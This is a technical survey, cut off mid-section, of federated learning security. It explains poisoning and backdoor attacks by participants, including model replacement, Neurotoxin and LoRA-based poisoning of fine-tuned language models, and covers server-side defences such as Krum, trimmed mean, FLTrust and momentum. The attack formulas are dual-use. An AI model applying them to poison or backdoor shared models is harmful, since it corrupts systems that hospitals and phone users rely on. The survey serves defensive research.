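# Trust problems in federated learning: poisoning by participants and privacy attacks by the server

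## How federated learning works and where each side must trust the other

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each participant (most papers say "client") trains the model for a while on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a coordinating server. The server combines the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people type and photograph a great deal that would improve a model but that they would rather not upload.

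Federated learning requires the server and the participants to trust each other. The server never sees the participants' data, so it cannot tell whether they computed their updates honestly. Participants also cannot observe what the server does with the updates they send.

### Models, gradients and updates

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting them until the formula's predictions fit the data. For example, a toy model with two parameters could predict how many days a patient needs to recover from an operation by multiplying a severity score by the first parameter and adding the second. With the parameters at (10, 20), it predicts 40 days for a patient with a severity score of 2. Neural networks work on the same principle but have far more parameters. One of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370.

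To train a model, a computer measures its error on some examples and works out the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error would grow as each parameter increased. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient lowers the error, and training repeats this many times. A participant's update is the total change from its training, calculated as the parameters afterwards minus the parameters before. In the toy model, the update is a pair of numbers.

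### One round of federated averaging

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template for a round that fits most systems. The server first picks some participants from those available; a phone might report for duty only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi. It sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server stops waiting for stragglers once enough updates have arrived, combines them and changes the model:

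G_t = G_(t-1) + sum of (w_i × update_i)

Here G_(t-1) is the model before the round, G_t the model after it, and w_i the weight of participant i, which is its share of all the training examples in the round. Suppose three hospitals train the recovery model, starting from (10, 20):

| Hospital | Patients | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (3, −4) | (0.3, −0.4) |
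| B | 300 | 0.3 | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.3, 0.6) |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1.0 | | (0.3, 0.8) |

The new model is (10.3, 20.8), which now predicts 41.4 days for the patient with severity 2. In the original algorithm, the participants return their whole retrained models and the server averages those, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

McMahan and colleagues describe two versions of the method. In federated stochastic gradient descent, or FedSGD, each participant sends the server a single gradient computed over all its data, and the server takes one step using the average. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each participant can take many steps before it reports. For example, a participant with 600 examples that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 steps. The extra computation is worthwhile because phones compute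 quickly but upload slowly, and FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often doesn't work. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, the averaged model performed badly. When both networks started from the same point, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting all the participants from the same model in each round.

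The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also affects privacy. FedSGD gives the server a raw gradient, while FedAvg shows it only the model before and after local training. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) say in *The Federation Strikes Back* that hiding the steps in between helps protect against attackers.

### Many phones or a few hospitals

Cross-device federated learning runs on phones and similar devices, while cross-silo federated learning runs among organisations such as hospitals or banks. According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), cross-device deployments have up to millions of participants and cross-silo deployments usually have no more than a hundred. Avent and colleagues estimate that in a typical phone deployment, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

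Google's Gboard keyboard for Android is a well-documented case of federated learning on phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that had learned from user data had done so through federated learning with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect what others see. The system relied on what the paper calls "a trusted server". Google has since put a successor into production, in which phones upload encrypted training examples and protected hardware on Google's side does the training, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Under the original definition this would hardly count as federated learning, since the data leaves the phone. Google researchers had already proposed a looser definition in *Federated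 Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), based on the control that participants keep over their data, wherever it is stored.

The Cancer AI Alliance links four American cancer centres, which are trying out its platform on eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes a model meant to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70 per cent of its own records and keeps the rest for testing. A central location then merges the training results and sends the updated model back to the centres. Dana-Farber, another member, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the alliance's backers.

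The two settings carry different risks, largely because they differ in the number of participants. An attacker who controls one hospital out of five takes part in every round and can adjust its attack as training goes on. If 1,000 phones are picked from 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds, an attacker who controls one phone has only about a one per cent chance of taking part even once. Anyone who wants to poison a model trained on phones therefore needs to control many phones or imitate them convincingly.

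Members of a small group can also learn more about one another's contributions. A hospital can subtract its own contribution from the change between two successive models, which leaves the combined contribution of the other hospitals. In a group of two, this is the other hospital's exact contribution.

Phone systems typically keep no identifier for each device. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also means the server cannot trace a bad update to a phone and exclude it. Hospitals, by contrast, are identified and bound by contract, and their partners can expel them. Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of the phones in a round to fail because of a flat battery or a lost connection, so a missing or garbled update is not evidence of an attack. The server has to proceed with the phones that respond, and an attacker can make sure that its own phone always does.

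### What each side sees and controls

A participant sees the full model in every round it joins. It controls its own data and, if it tampers with the training program, everything in its update. It does not see the other participants' data or updates, and it cannot tell whether the server combined the updates correctly or sent everyone the same model.

The server chooses who takes part, what model and program they receive and how their updates count. In the basic scheme it sees each update separately, and an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that in logistic regression, a basic model for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient is a scaled copy of the input data. McMahan and colleagues had noted earlier, in a footnote, that if a model has a separate input for each word, the non-zero entries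 of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They also concede that federated learning still requires "some trust of the server".

It is hard for participants to check what the server does. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in Google's older system, a phone owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the program on the phone but could not verify what ran on the server. Even the differential privacy of the Gboard models depended on the server actually adding the required random noise.

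### Who attacks, and what they attack

Either side can attack, and the target can be the model or somebody's private data, which makes four cases.

| Attacker | Against the model | Against private data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Poisoning: they send updates, or train on data, chosen to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker picked | They study the models they receive, and may send crafted updates, to learn about other participants' data |
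| Server | It alters the combined model directly | It reconstructs training data from the updates, or sends out a doctored model that makes the updates reveal more |

All four attacks appear in the research literature, though poisoning by participants and spying by the server are by far the best known. Avent and colleagues mention that whoever takes over the server can easily corrupt the model, but they don't pursue the case because it is much the same in an ordinary data centre. That is reasonable when the server's operator owns the model and has no reason to corrupt it, but less so for a hospital that will treat patients with a model merged somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues call it worrying that an ordinary participant can attack privacy by watching the shared model change and choosing what to upload.

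How much an attacker can do depends on which rules it is willing or able to break. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. For Daly and colleagues, this is someone inside the company who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot deploy new code there. A malicious attacker departs from the protocol. In *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) call such a participant, which may send anything, "Byzantine"; the wider literature also applies the word to machines that merely malfunction. A defence against an honest-but-curious server may fail completely against a malicious one, so it matters which attacker a privacy claim assumes.

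Attackers can also collude. Participants may coordinate their updates within a round or pass what they have learned to accomplices in later rounds, and a server may have accomplices among the participants. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker runs many fake participants to overcome the small odds of any one phone being picked. A malicious server can also create fake participants. If it fills 99 of the 100 places in a round with them, it knows 99 of the updates and can subtract them from the total to get the one real participant's update.

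### Why the two problems get in each other's way

The simplest defence against poisoning is to limit the size of each update. An update's size is measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hospital A's update of (3, −4) has a norm of 5, while B's is about 2.2 and C's about 1.1. Clipping shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a set limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 2.5, A's update becomes (1.5, −2), the other two don't change, and the round ends at (10.15, 21) instead of (10.3, 20.8).

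If hospital A is malicious and sends (30, −40), the model lands at (13, 17.2) without clipping. With clipping, A's update again shrinks to (1.5, −2) and the model again ends at (10.15, 21). Clipping contains the damage, but it does not distinguish the attacker from the honest hospital with the large update, whose contribution it cut in half.

Honest participants send unusual updates because their data differ, a condition called heterogeneity, or non-IID data in the technical literature. Hospital A may be a small clinic with unusually old patients, and speakers of British and American English type different things into their phones. A server that discards whatever looks unusual will discard the clinic's updates, but will still accept an attacker's if they stay within the normal range. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*,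 add that heterogeneity also helps privacy attacks, since distinctive data make it easier to infer whether a particular record was used in training.

The server has to look at A's update to clip it or to notice that it points away from B's and C's. Most forms of robust aggregation, the rules for combining updates that limit the influence of a bad minority, need the same access. But a server with that access can also search A's update for patient records. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, removes that access, and Avent and colleagues point out that it makes most defences against poisoning harder to apply. In the example, the server would see only a weighted total of (3, −2.8), so it could not search A's update for patient records, clip that update, or find out which of the three hospitals had sent it.

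## How participants poison the shared model

A malicious participant can poison the model in two ways. In data poisoning, it alters its training examples and then runs the normal training program on them. In model poisoning, it bypasses the program and writes the update directly. Most of the attacks described here date from 2018 to 2024 and were tested on small image and text models. Their reported figures are useful for comparing attacks, but they are weak evidence of how the attacks would affect a current system.

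### Altered data and altered updates

Label flipping is the simplest kind of data poisoning. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tried a version for handwritten digits in which a device relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on, then trains as usual. Anyone who can edit the data can do this without changing the software.

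Model poisoning requires control of the software too, for example through malware on a phone, and it gives the attacker much more power. An attacker who writes the update can send any numbers, while the normal program can send only updates that result from training on some set of examples at the prescribed learning rate and for the prescribed number of steps. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, point out that it is also hard to find examples that would produce a desired update.

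Fang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 devices that trained a network to recognise digits. The attacker controlled 20 of the devices. The server used one of three rules meant to resist bad updates. Krum adopts the single model closest to its neighbours, trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median keeps the middle value. The table gives the share of digits that the finished model misclassified.

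| Server's rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Written updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |

The attacker wrote these updates using only what it could see on its own 20 devices. When it also knew what the honest devices would send, the error rates rose to 77, 23 and 32 per cent.

### Wrecking the model or planting a backdoor

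An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs, perhaps to sabotage a competitor, while a backdoor leaves its ordinary performance unchanged. Researchers disagree about which is worse. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, call untargeted attacks "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing later and the server can see that something is wrong. The server can then block groups of participants and watch whether training recovers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider untargeted attacks the more severe threat, since they can cripple the model for everyone. If the operator tests its models before release, a backdoor is probably the greater danger, because a crippled model would never reach users. But an untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by only a few points might still pass those tests, since the operator could easily blame difficult data.

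Some backdoors respond to an artificial mark, such as a small pattern of pixels, which the attacker has to add to an image when the model is in use. Others respond to something that occurs naturally, so they work on other people's photographs and sentences without further action by the attacker. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

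The two-parameter model of recovery times has no room for a backdoor, because changing either parameter shifts the forecast for nearly every patient. A neural network with millions of parameters has plenty of spare capacity to learn one alongside its main task, and the usual accuracy tests measure only how well it has learned the main task.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who trains a backdoored model on its own device still has to get it through the averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues solved this with a method they call model replacement, which follows directly from the averaging formula. Suppose n participants with equal weights take part in a round. G is the current model and X is the model the attacker wants everyone to receive. The server computes:

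new model = G + (1/n) × (attacker's update + sum of honest updates)

Setting the new model equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives:

attacker's update = n × (X − G) − sum of honest updates

The attacker doesn't know the last term, but late in training it can ignore it. By then the model has learned what the participants' data have in common. The remaining honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data, so they point in different directions and nearly cancel. This leaves:

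attacker's update ≈ n × (X − G)

For example, ten participants are training the recovery model, which stands at (10, 20), and one of them is an attacker who wants to move it to (10.3, 19.6), a change of (0.3, −0.4). The other nine send updates that each have a norm of about 0.5 but add up to only (0.1, 0.2). If the attacker sends (0.3, −0.4), the model moves to (10.04, 19.98), so the attack has almost no effect. If the attacker multiplies that update by ten and sends (3, −4), the model moves to (10.31, 19.62), almost where the attacker wanted it.

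With unequal weights, the attacker divides its update by its own weight instead of multiplying it by n. A hospital with a weight of 0.1 multiplies by 10, and one with a weight of 0.6 by about 1.7. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 10 of 100 participants took part in each round, but the factor was 100 because the server applied only a tenth of the average update.

With model replacement, one attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning failed completely under the same conditions. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1 per cent of the participants did as well on images as data poisoning with 20 per cent. For word prediction with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers using model replacement reached a success rate of 50 per cent. Matching this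 with data poisoning took 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 per cent (about 2,000) according to its results. By either figure, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many attackers.

The method's weakness is that it produces large updates. In the example, the attacker's update has a norm of 5, ten times that of the honest ones. A server that clips every update to a norm of 0.5 turns (3, −4) back into (0.3, −0.4), which undoes the scaling exactly. The update is smallest when the backdoor has a rare trigger and a common final word. With a scaling factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved this to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the less common "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

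Bagdasaryan and colleagues also developed ways to hide the attack. The attacker can keep its scaled update within the server's limit, or train the backdoored model with an added penalty for anything the server's detector would flag. It can also split the change among several participants. With five attackers among the 100 participants in a round, the backdoor succeeded half the time, although each update looked normal.

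*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than slowly building up a backdoor over many rounds. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, had already objected that model replacement requires the attacker to wait until training is nearly finished and to know details such as the number of participants. The need for such details is the weaker objection, since an attacker can raise the scaling factor round by round and check whether the backdoor works, and factors below the ideal one also gave good results. The timing matters more because honest training quickly overwrote backdoors from the very early rounds.

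### Small shifts in the wrong direction

Other attacks avoid large updates. The one in *A Little Is Enough* exploits the differences among honest updates. The attacker uses data from the participants it controls to estimate the average and standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the honest values for each parameter. Those participants then all send the average plus z standard deviations. A larger z does more damage but makes the malicious updates easier to filter out.

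Baruch and colleagues illustrate the choice of z with 50 participants, 24 of them controlled by the attacker. A majority is 26, so the attacker's value becomes the median if two honest values lie beyond it. They therefore look for the point that 48 of the 50 values, or 96 per cent, should fall below, and get a z of 1.75. This is somewhat optimistic, because only 26 participants are honest, and 4 per cent of 26 is about one value rather than the two needed. In their experiments they used shifts of 1.5 standard deviations or less.

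An experiment tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The attacker controlled a fifth of the participants and used a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent with plain averaging, 45 per cent with trimmed mean and 66 per cent with Krum. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift with all the honest updates, but it offers no protection against model replacement. The experiment also assumed that every participant's data came from the same distribution. When participants' data differ in distribution, the attacker has a wider range to hide in, but the participants it controls are a poorer guide to everyone else's updates.

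Fang and colleagues choose the direction of the shift more carefully. The attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter and pushes it the other way. Suppose the server uses trimmed mean, honest training would raise a parameter, and the honest values for it range from −1 to 1. The attacker's 20 devices all send values slightly below −1. The server drops the 20 lowest values, which are the attacker's, and the 20 highest, which are all honest, so the average of the rest is too low.

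Against Krum, the attacker searches for the largest step in the wrong direction that the server would still accept. It sends the resulting model from one device and nearly identical models from its others, so that the malicious model has close neighbours.

Min-Max, one of the attacks in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, doesn't require the attacker to know the server's rule. It starts from the average honest update and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, subject to one limit:

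largest distance from the malicious update to any honest update ≤ largest distance between any two honest updates

In the recovery model, hospitals A, B and C sent the updates (3, −4), (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1). Their unweighted average is (1.17, −0.33), and the two furthest apart, A's and B's, are 6.3 from each other. An attacker who moves in the direction opposite to the average can go as far as (−1.51, 0.43) without being more than 6.3 from any hospital's update. If a fourth hospital sends that update, the average shrinks to (0.50, −0.14), less than half of what it was. The malicious update is also closer to B's and C's updates than A's is, so a server that discards the biggest outlier would discard A's honest update.

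Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 in which a fifth of the participants were malicious and could not see the honest participants' updates. The attack by Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and the one from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it by 30.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks reduced it by 44.5 points without knowledge of the server's aggregation rule and by 45.6 points with it, so keeping the rule secret protected the model very little.

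### Backdoors that honest training does not overwrite

A backdoor disappears if honest participants keep changing the parameters that hold it. In the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, about 94 per cent of the parameters encode individual words. Of these, a participant changes only the ones for words in its own data, so a backdoor stays in place if hardly anyone uses the words in its trigger.

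Wang and colleagues build on this with edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs that the model would normally get right. In separate experiments, they labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Formally, every targeted input has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. They exclude a probability of exactly zero because inputs that never occur are easier to detect.

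This makes data poisoning useful again. The attacker runs the normal training program on a mix of ordinary examples and rare, mislabelled ones, with the rare ones making up more than half. An attacker who also controls the software can keep pulling its model back to within a set distance of the shared one during training, so that clipping has no effect. Controlling 0.5 to 1 per cent of all participants was enough to plant these backdoors. The attack weakened when honest participants held correctly labelled copies of the same pictures, but was still fairly strong when they held half of them. It is most likely to harm small groups whose handwriting, clothing or language is rare in the training data.

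Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for any possible backdoor is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out finding the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

Neurotoxin relies on parameters that honest training rarely changes, rather than on rare inputs as an edge-case backdoor does. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) note in *Neurotoxin* that most of an honest update's norm comes from a small share of its parameters. The attacker therefore finds the few per cent of parameters that changed most in the shared model's previous round and trains the backdoor into the others. For example, if the last round changed the recovery model by (0.3, 0.8), the attacker would change only the first parameter.

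"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" tests the Neurotoxin attack on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, with a server that clips every update. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 per cent success within 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50 per cent for 67. Across ten image and text tasks, the paper reports that Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted about twice as long as those from the best earlier attacks. This matters because a system that trains on phones may continue training long after the attacker's devices have taken part.

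Attackers who work together can split the trigger among themselves. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a pixel pattern into four pieces and gave one to each of four malicious participants. Each participant trained on images marked with only its own piece, but the shared model responded more strongly to the whole pattern than to any piece. On handwritten digits, the split trigger still worked 89 per cent of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21 per cent for a whole trigger planted by a single attacker. This test used model replacement with a scaling factor of 100, which made the updates large enough that a server checking their size could have caught them.

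### Fake participants and pressure over many rounds

An attacker can run a Sybil attack, which adds fake participants, instead of breaking into real phones. For example, software on a laptop can imitate Android devices. *MPAF* (2022) was the first model poisoning attack designed for fake participants, and it starts from the premise that they cost much less than compromised ones. But they hold no real data, so they show the attacker only the shared model in each round. In MPAF, the attacker picks a bad model as the target, subtracts the current model from it and has every fake participant send a magnified version of the difference.

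*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that attacks like this partly cancel themselves out. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 35 per cent of the entries in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next. Raising a parameter by 0.3 in one round and lowering it by 0.3 in the next leaves it unchanged, while raising it by 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds moves it by 10.

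In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker picks a fixed direction at the start by choosing at random whether to push each parameter up or down. The attacker estimates the honest updates by comparing successive shared models and subtracting its own contribution, then gives the entries in its fake updates the same relative sizes. If the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen direction no better than chance, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them 30 per cent smaller.

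Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 real participants and 240 fake ones, on five datasets and with nine ways of combining updates. In 29 of the 45 cases, the final model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The attacker knew neither the honest updates nor the server's rule for combining them, but did need many fakes. At the same ratio, attacking a system with 100 million real phones would take 20 million fake ones, which could still be expensive even if each fake costs little. Hospitals that know one another through contracts would be even harder to imitate.

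The attacks demand quite different things of the attacker:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | The current model and roughly how much its update counts | The software of one participant, in one late round |
| A Little Is Enough | The average and spread of honest updates, estimated from its own participants | A representative share of participants, about a fifth in the tests |
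| Fang and colleagues | The direction of honest training and the server's rule, or good guesses at both | 20 of 100 devices in the main tests |
| Min-Max | The honest updates, or estimates of them | A fifth of participants in the tests |
| Edge-case backdoor, data only | Which inputs are rare among the other participants | The data of 0.5 to 1% of participants |
| Neurotoxin | How the model changed in the previous round | One device in ten, in at least 40 rounds |
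| Distributed trigger | Which piece of the pattern each accomplice uses | Several participants, and the inputs when the model is in use |
| PoisonedFL | The shared model in successive rounds | One fake participant for every five real ones in the tests |

### Poisoning fine-tuned language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Sending changes to billions of parameters would be slow, so participants often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave the original parameters unchanged and train two small matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to a much larger matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a typical A and B might have 65,536 entries in total.

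*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning. Participants send the matrices A and B separately, and the server never checks their product, even though only the product changes the model. An attacker can therefore send an A and a B that each look normal but multiply to a harmful change.

The idea also works with single numbers. Suppose one honest participant sends A = 2 and B = 0.5, and another sends A = 0.5 and B = 2, so that both products are 1. An attacker who sends A = 2 and B = 2 stays within the range of honest values for each, but the product is 4. The attacker needs no training data and no accomplices. Dong and colleagues demonstrated the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2, where standard anomaly detectors missed it. A server could check the product of the matrices, but it would then have to process the full-sized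 changes that LoRA is meant to avoid.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) likewise reports that federated language models are highly vulnerable to malicious participants and that traditional statistical defences fail when participants fine-tune with methods such as LoRA. It also finds that malicious and honest LoRA updates form different patterns, which a small classifier can learn to tell apart. The classifier doesn't transfer well from one language model to another, even with identical training data. It may also become less reliable in later rounds as honest updates change, which would favour an attacker who behaves normally until then.

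## How the server can limit poisoned updates

Poisoned updates damage the model when the server averages them with honest ones, so most defences replace the average with a rule that extreme values affect less. Suppose four honest participants send the one-parameter updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and an attacker sends −20. The mean is −3.16, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, and so is the mean of the three values left after the server drops the highest and the lowest. Both results are close to the honest participants' average of 1.05, and neither rule requires the server to identify the attacker.

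Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant that knows the other updates can dictate the result of any fixed weighted sum, much as in model replacement. The server therefore cannot stop such an attack by choosing better weights for the average.

### Median and trimmed mean

Real updates have many entries, and the server can apply either rule to each entry separately. If x_1, ..., x_n are the updates and k is one of the parameters, the combined update has these entries:

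median: g_k = middle value of x_1k, ..., x_nk

trimmed mean: g_k = average of x_1k, ..., x_nk without the b highest and b lowest values

The three hospitals training the recovery model sent (3, −4), (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1). Taking the median of each entry separately gives (1, 1), an update that no hospital sent. Its first entry comes from hospital B and its second from hospital C.

The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the participants are attackers. For the trimmed mean, b must be at least the number of attackers, so the server has to guess an upper limit on that number. With b = 1, a second attacker's value of −20 would not be trimmed.

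A value within the range of honest gradients can still be wrong. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the honest gradients but has the opposite sign to their average.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy attackers can cost when all the data come from the same distribution. Suppose n participants hold s examples each and a share α of them are attackers. For problems whose error has a single, well-defined lowest point, no method can reliably get the parameters closer to their ideal values than roughly

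α/√s + 1/√(ns)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too if each participant has enough examples. With 100 participants, 10 per cent of them attackers, and 10,000 examples each, both terms of the rate are 0.001, so the attackers about double the error. Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term, which is the error that would remain without attackers.

### Krum and its extensions

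Krum compares whole updates. If the server expects up to f attackers among n participants, it gives each update a score:

score of x_i = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to x_i

The server then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the opening example with f = 1, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the update's two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and −20 scores about 878. The server breaks the tie by participant number and picks 1.0.

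The score counts only the nearest updates because otherwise one attacker could send a huge update that drags the overall centre away from the honest participants, and an accomplice could send exactly that centre and have it selected.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of participants. This allows slightly fewer than half of the participants to be attackers. But the proof also requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and to differ little from one another. With ten participants and two attackers, the true gradient must be more than six times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest update. This condition becomes harder to meet as training progresses, because the gradient shrinks.

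Adopting a single update also means that an attacker whose update is chosen controls the whole model for that round. In an experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), only one of the ten participants was malicious, but Krum chose its update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker planted its backdoor, and the model still performed well otherwise.

MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Practitioners generally prefer it, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Bulyan adds a trimmed mean to Krum to block updates that are close to the others overall but extreme in a few entries.

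All these methods compare every pair of updates. That is 1,225 pairs for 50 phones but about 12.5 million for 5,000, and each comparison involves every model parameter.

### Clipping, trusted data and clustering

In norm clipping, the server shrinks long updates to a limit τ by replacing each update x with

x × min(1, τ/‖x‖)

If a share δ of equally weighted participants are attackers, they can contribute at most δ × τ to the average. The defence doesn't fail abruptly at any particular share, but it always allows some damage. With a limit τ of 1.2, the −20 in the opening example becomes −1.2 and the overall average is 0.6, compared with 1.05 for the honest participants alone.

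FLTrust uses outside information. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own, then measures how closely each participant's update points in the same direction as its own:

similarity = max(0, (x · s) / (‖x‖ × ‖s‖))

Here x is the participant's update, s is the server's, and x · s is the sum of the products of their entries. The server weights each update by the result, which is 1 if the update points in the same direction as the server's and 0 if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. If the server's own update to the recovery model is (1, 1), hospital B scores 0.95, C scores 0.32 and A scores 0. Hospital A would have no influence, even if it is honest and treats unusually old patients who are missing from the server's data.

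Other defences sort the updates into clusters and try to keep the honest one. A simple version makes two clusters and keeps the larger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates when nobody is attacking and keeps the malicious ones when attackers are in the majority. FLAME avoids forcing a split by using an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters. However, honest updates from unusual participants may look like outliers, while coordinated malicious ones form a dense group.

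In the table, n is the number of participants and d the number of parameters.

| Rule | Attackers tolerated | What the server needs besides the updates | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Under half | Nothing | n × d |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share trimmed at each end | An upper limit on the number of attackers | n × log n × d |
| Krum | Slightly under half | An upper limit on the number of attackers | n² × d |
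| Norm clipping | No threshold; damage grows with their share | A suitable size limit | n × d |
| FLTrust | Possibly a majority, if the clean data are good enough | Clean, representative data | n × d, plus the server's own training |
| FLAME and similar clustering | Usually under half | Suitable clustering settings | n² × d if it compares every pair |

The limits for the median, trimmed mean and Krum come from proofs that cover any attack, as long as their assumptions hold. For FLTrust and clustering, the table describes what the designs allow, and how well these methods work in practice depends heavily on the attack.

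### Tailored attacks and the value of memory

Fang and colleagues beat Krum by searching for the most harmful update it would still accept, and an attacker can do the same against other rules. A short update in a harmful direction gets past clipping. An update gets past FLTrust if its direction is close enough to that of the server's own update to receive a positive score. Small shifts in a consistent direction then add up over many rounds, as in PoisonedFL.

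Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that rules without memory cannot prevent this. Their theorem covers every method that would give the same result if the participants' identities were shuffled in each round, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method, with enough participants, there is a training problem on which the error stays above a fixed level proportional to the attackers' share and to the variance of honest gradients. This holds even when all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution.

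Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_t = (1 − β) × g_t + β × m_(t−1)

Here g_t is the participant's gradient in round t, m_t is what it sends, and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten rounds. Random noise in honest gradients partly cancels out, which cuts its variance to about a tenth and its standard deviation to about a third. An attacker's steady push in one direction does not cancel, so a push of one standard deviation, which would not stand out among raw gradients, is now about three standard deviations from the honest average.

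Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a starting point v, usually the previous round's result:

new v = v + (1/n) × sum of (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

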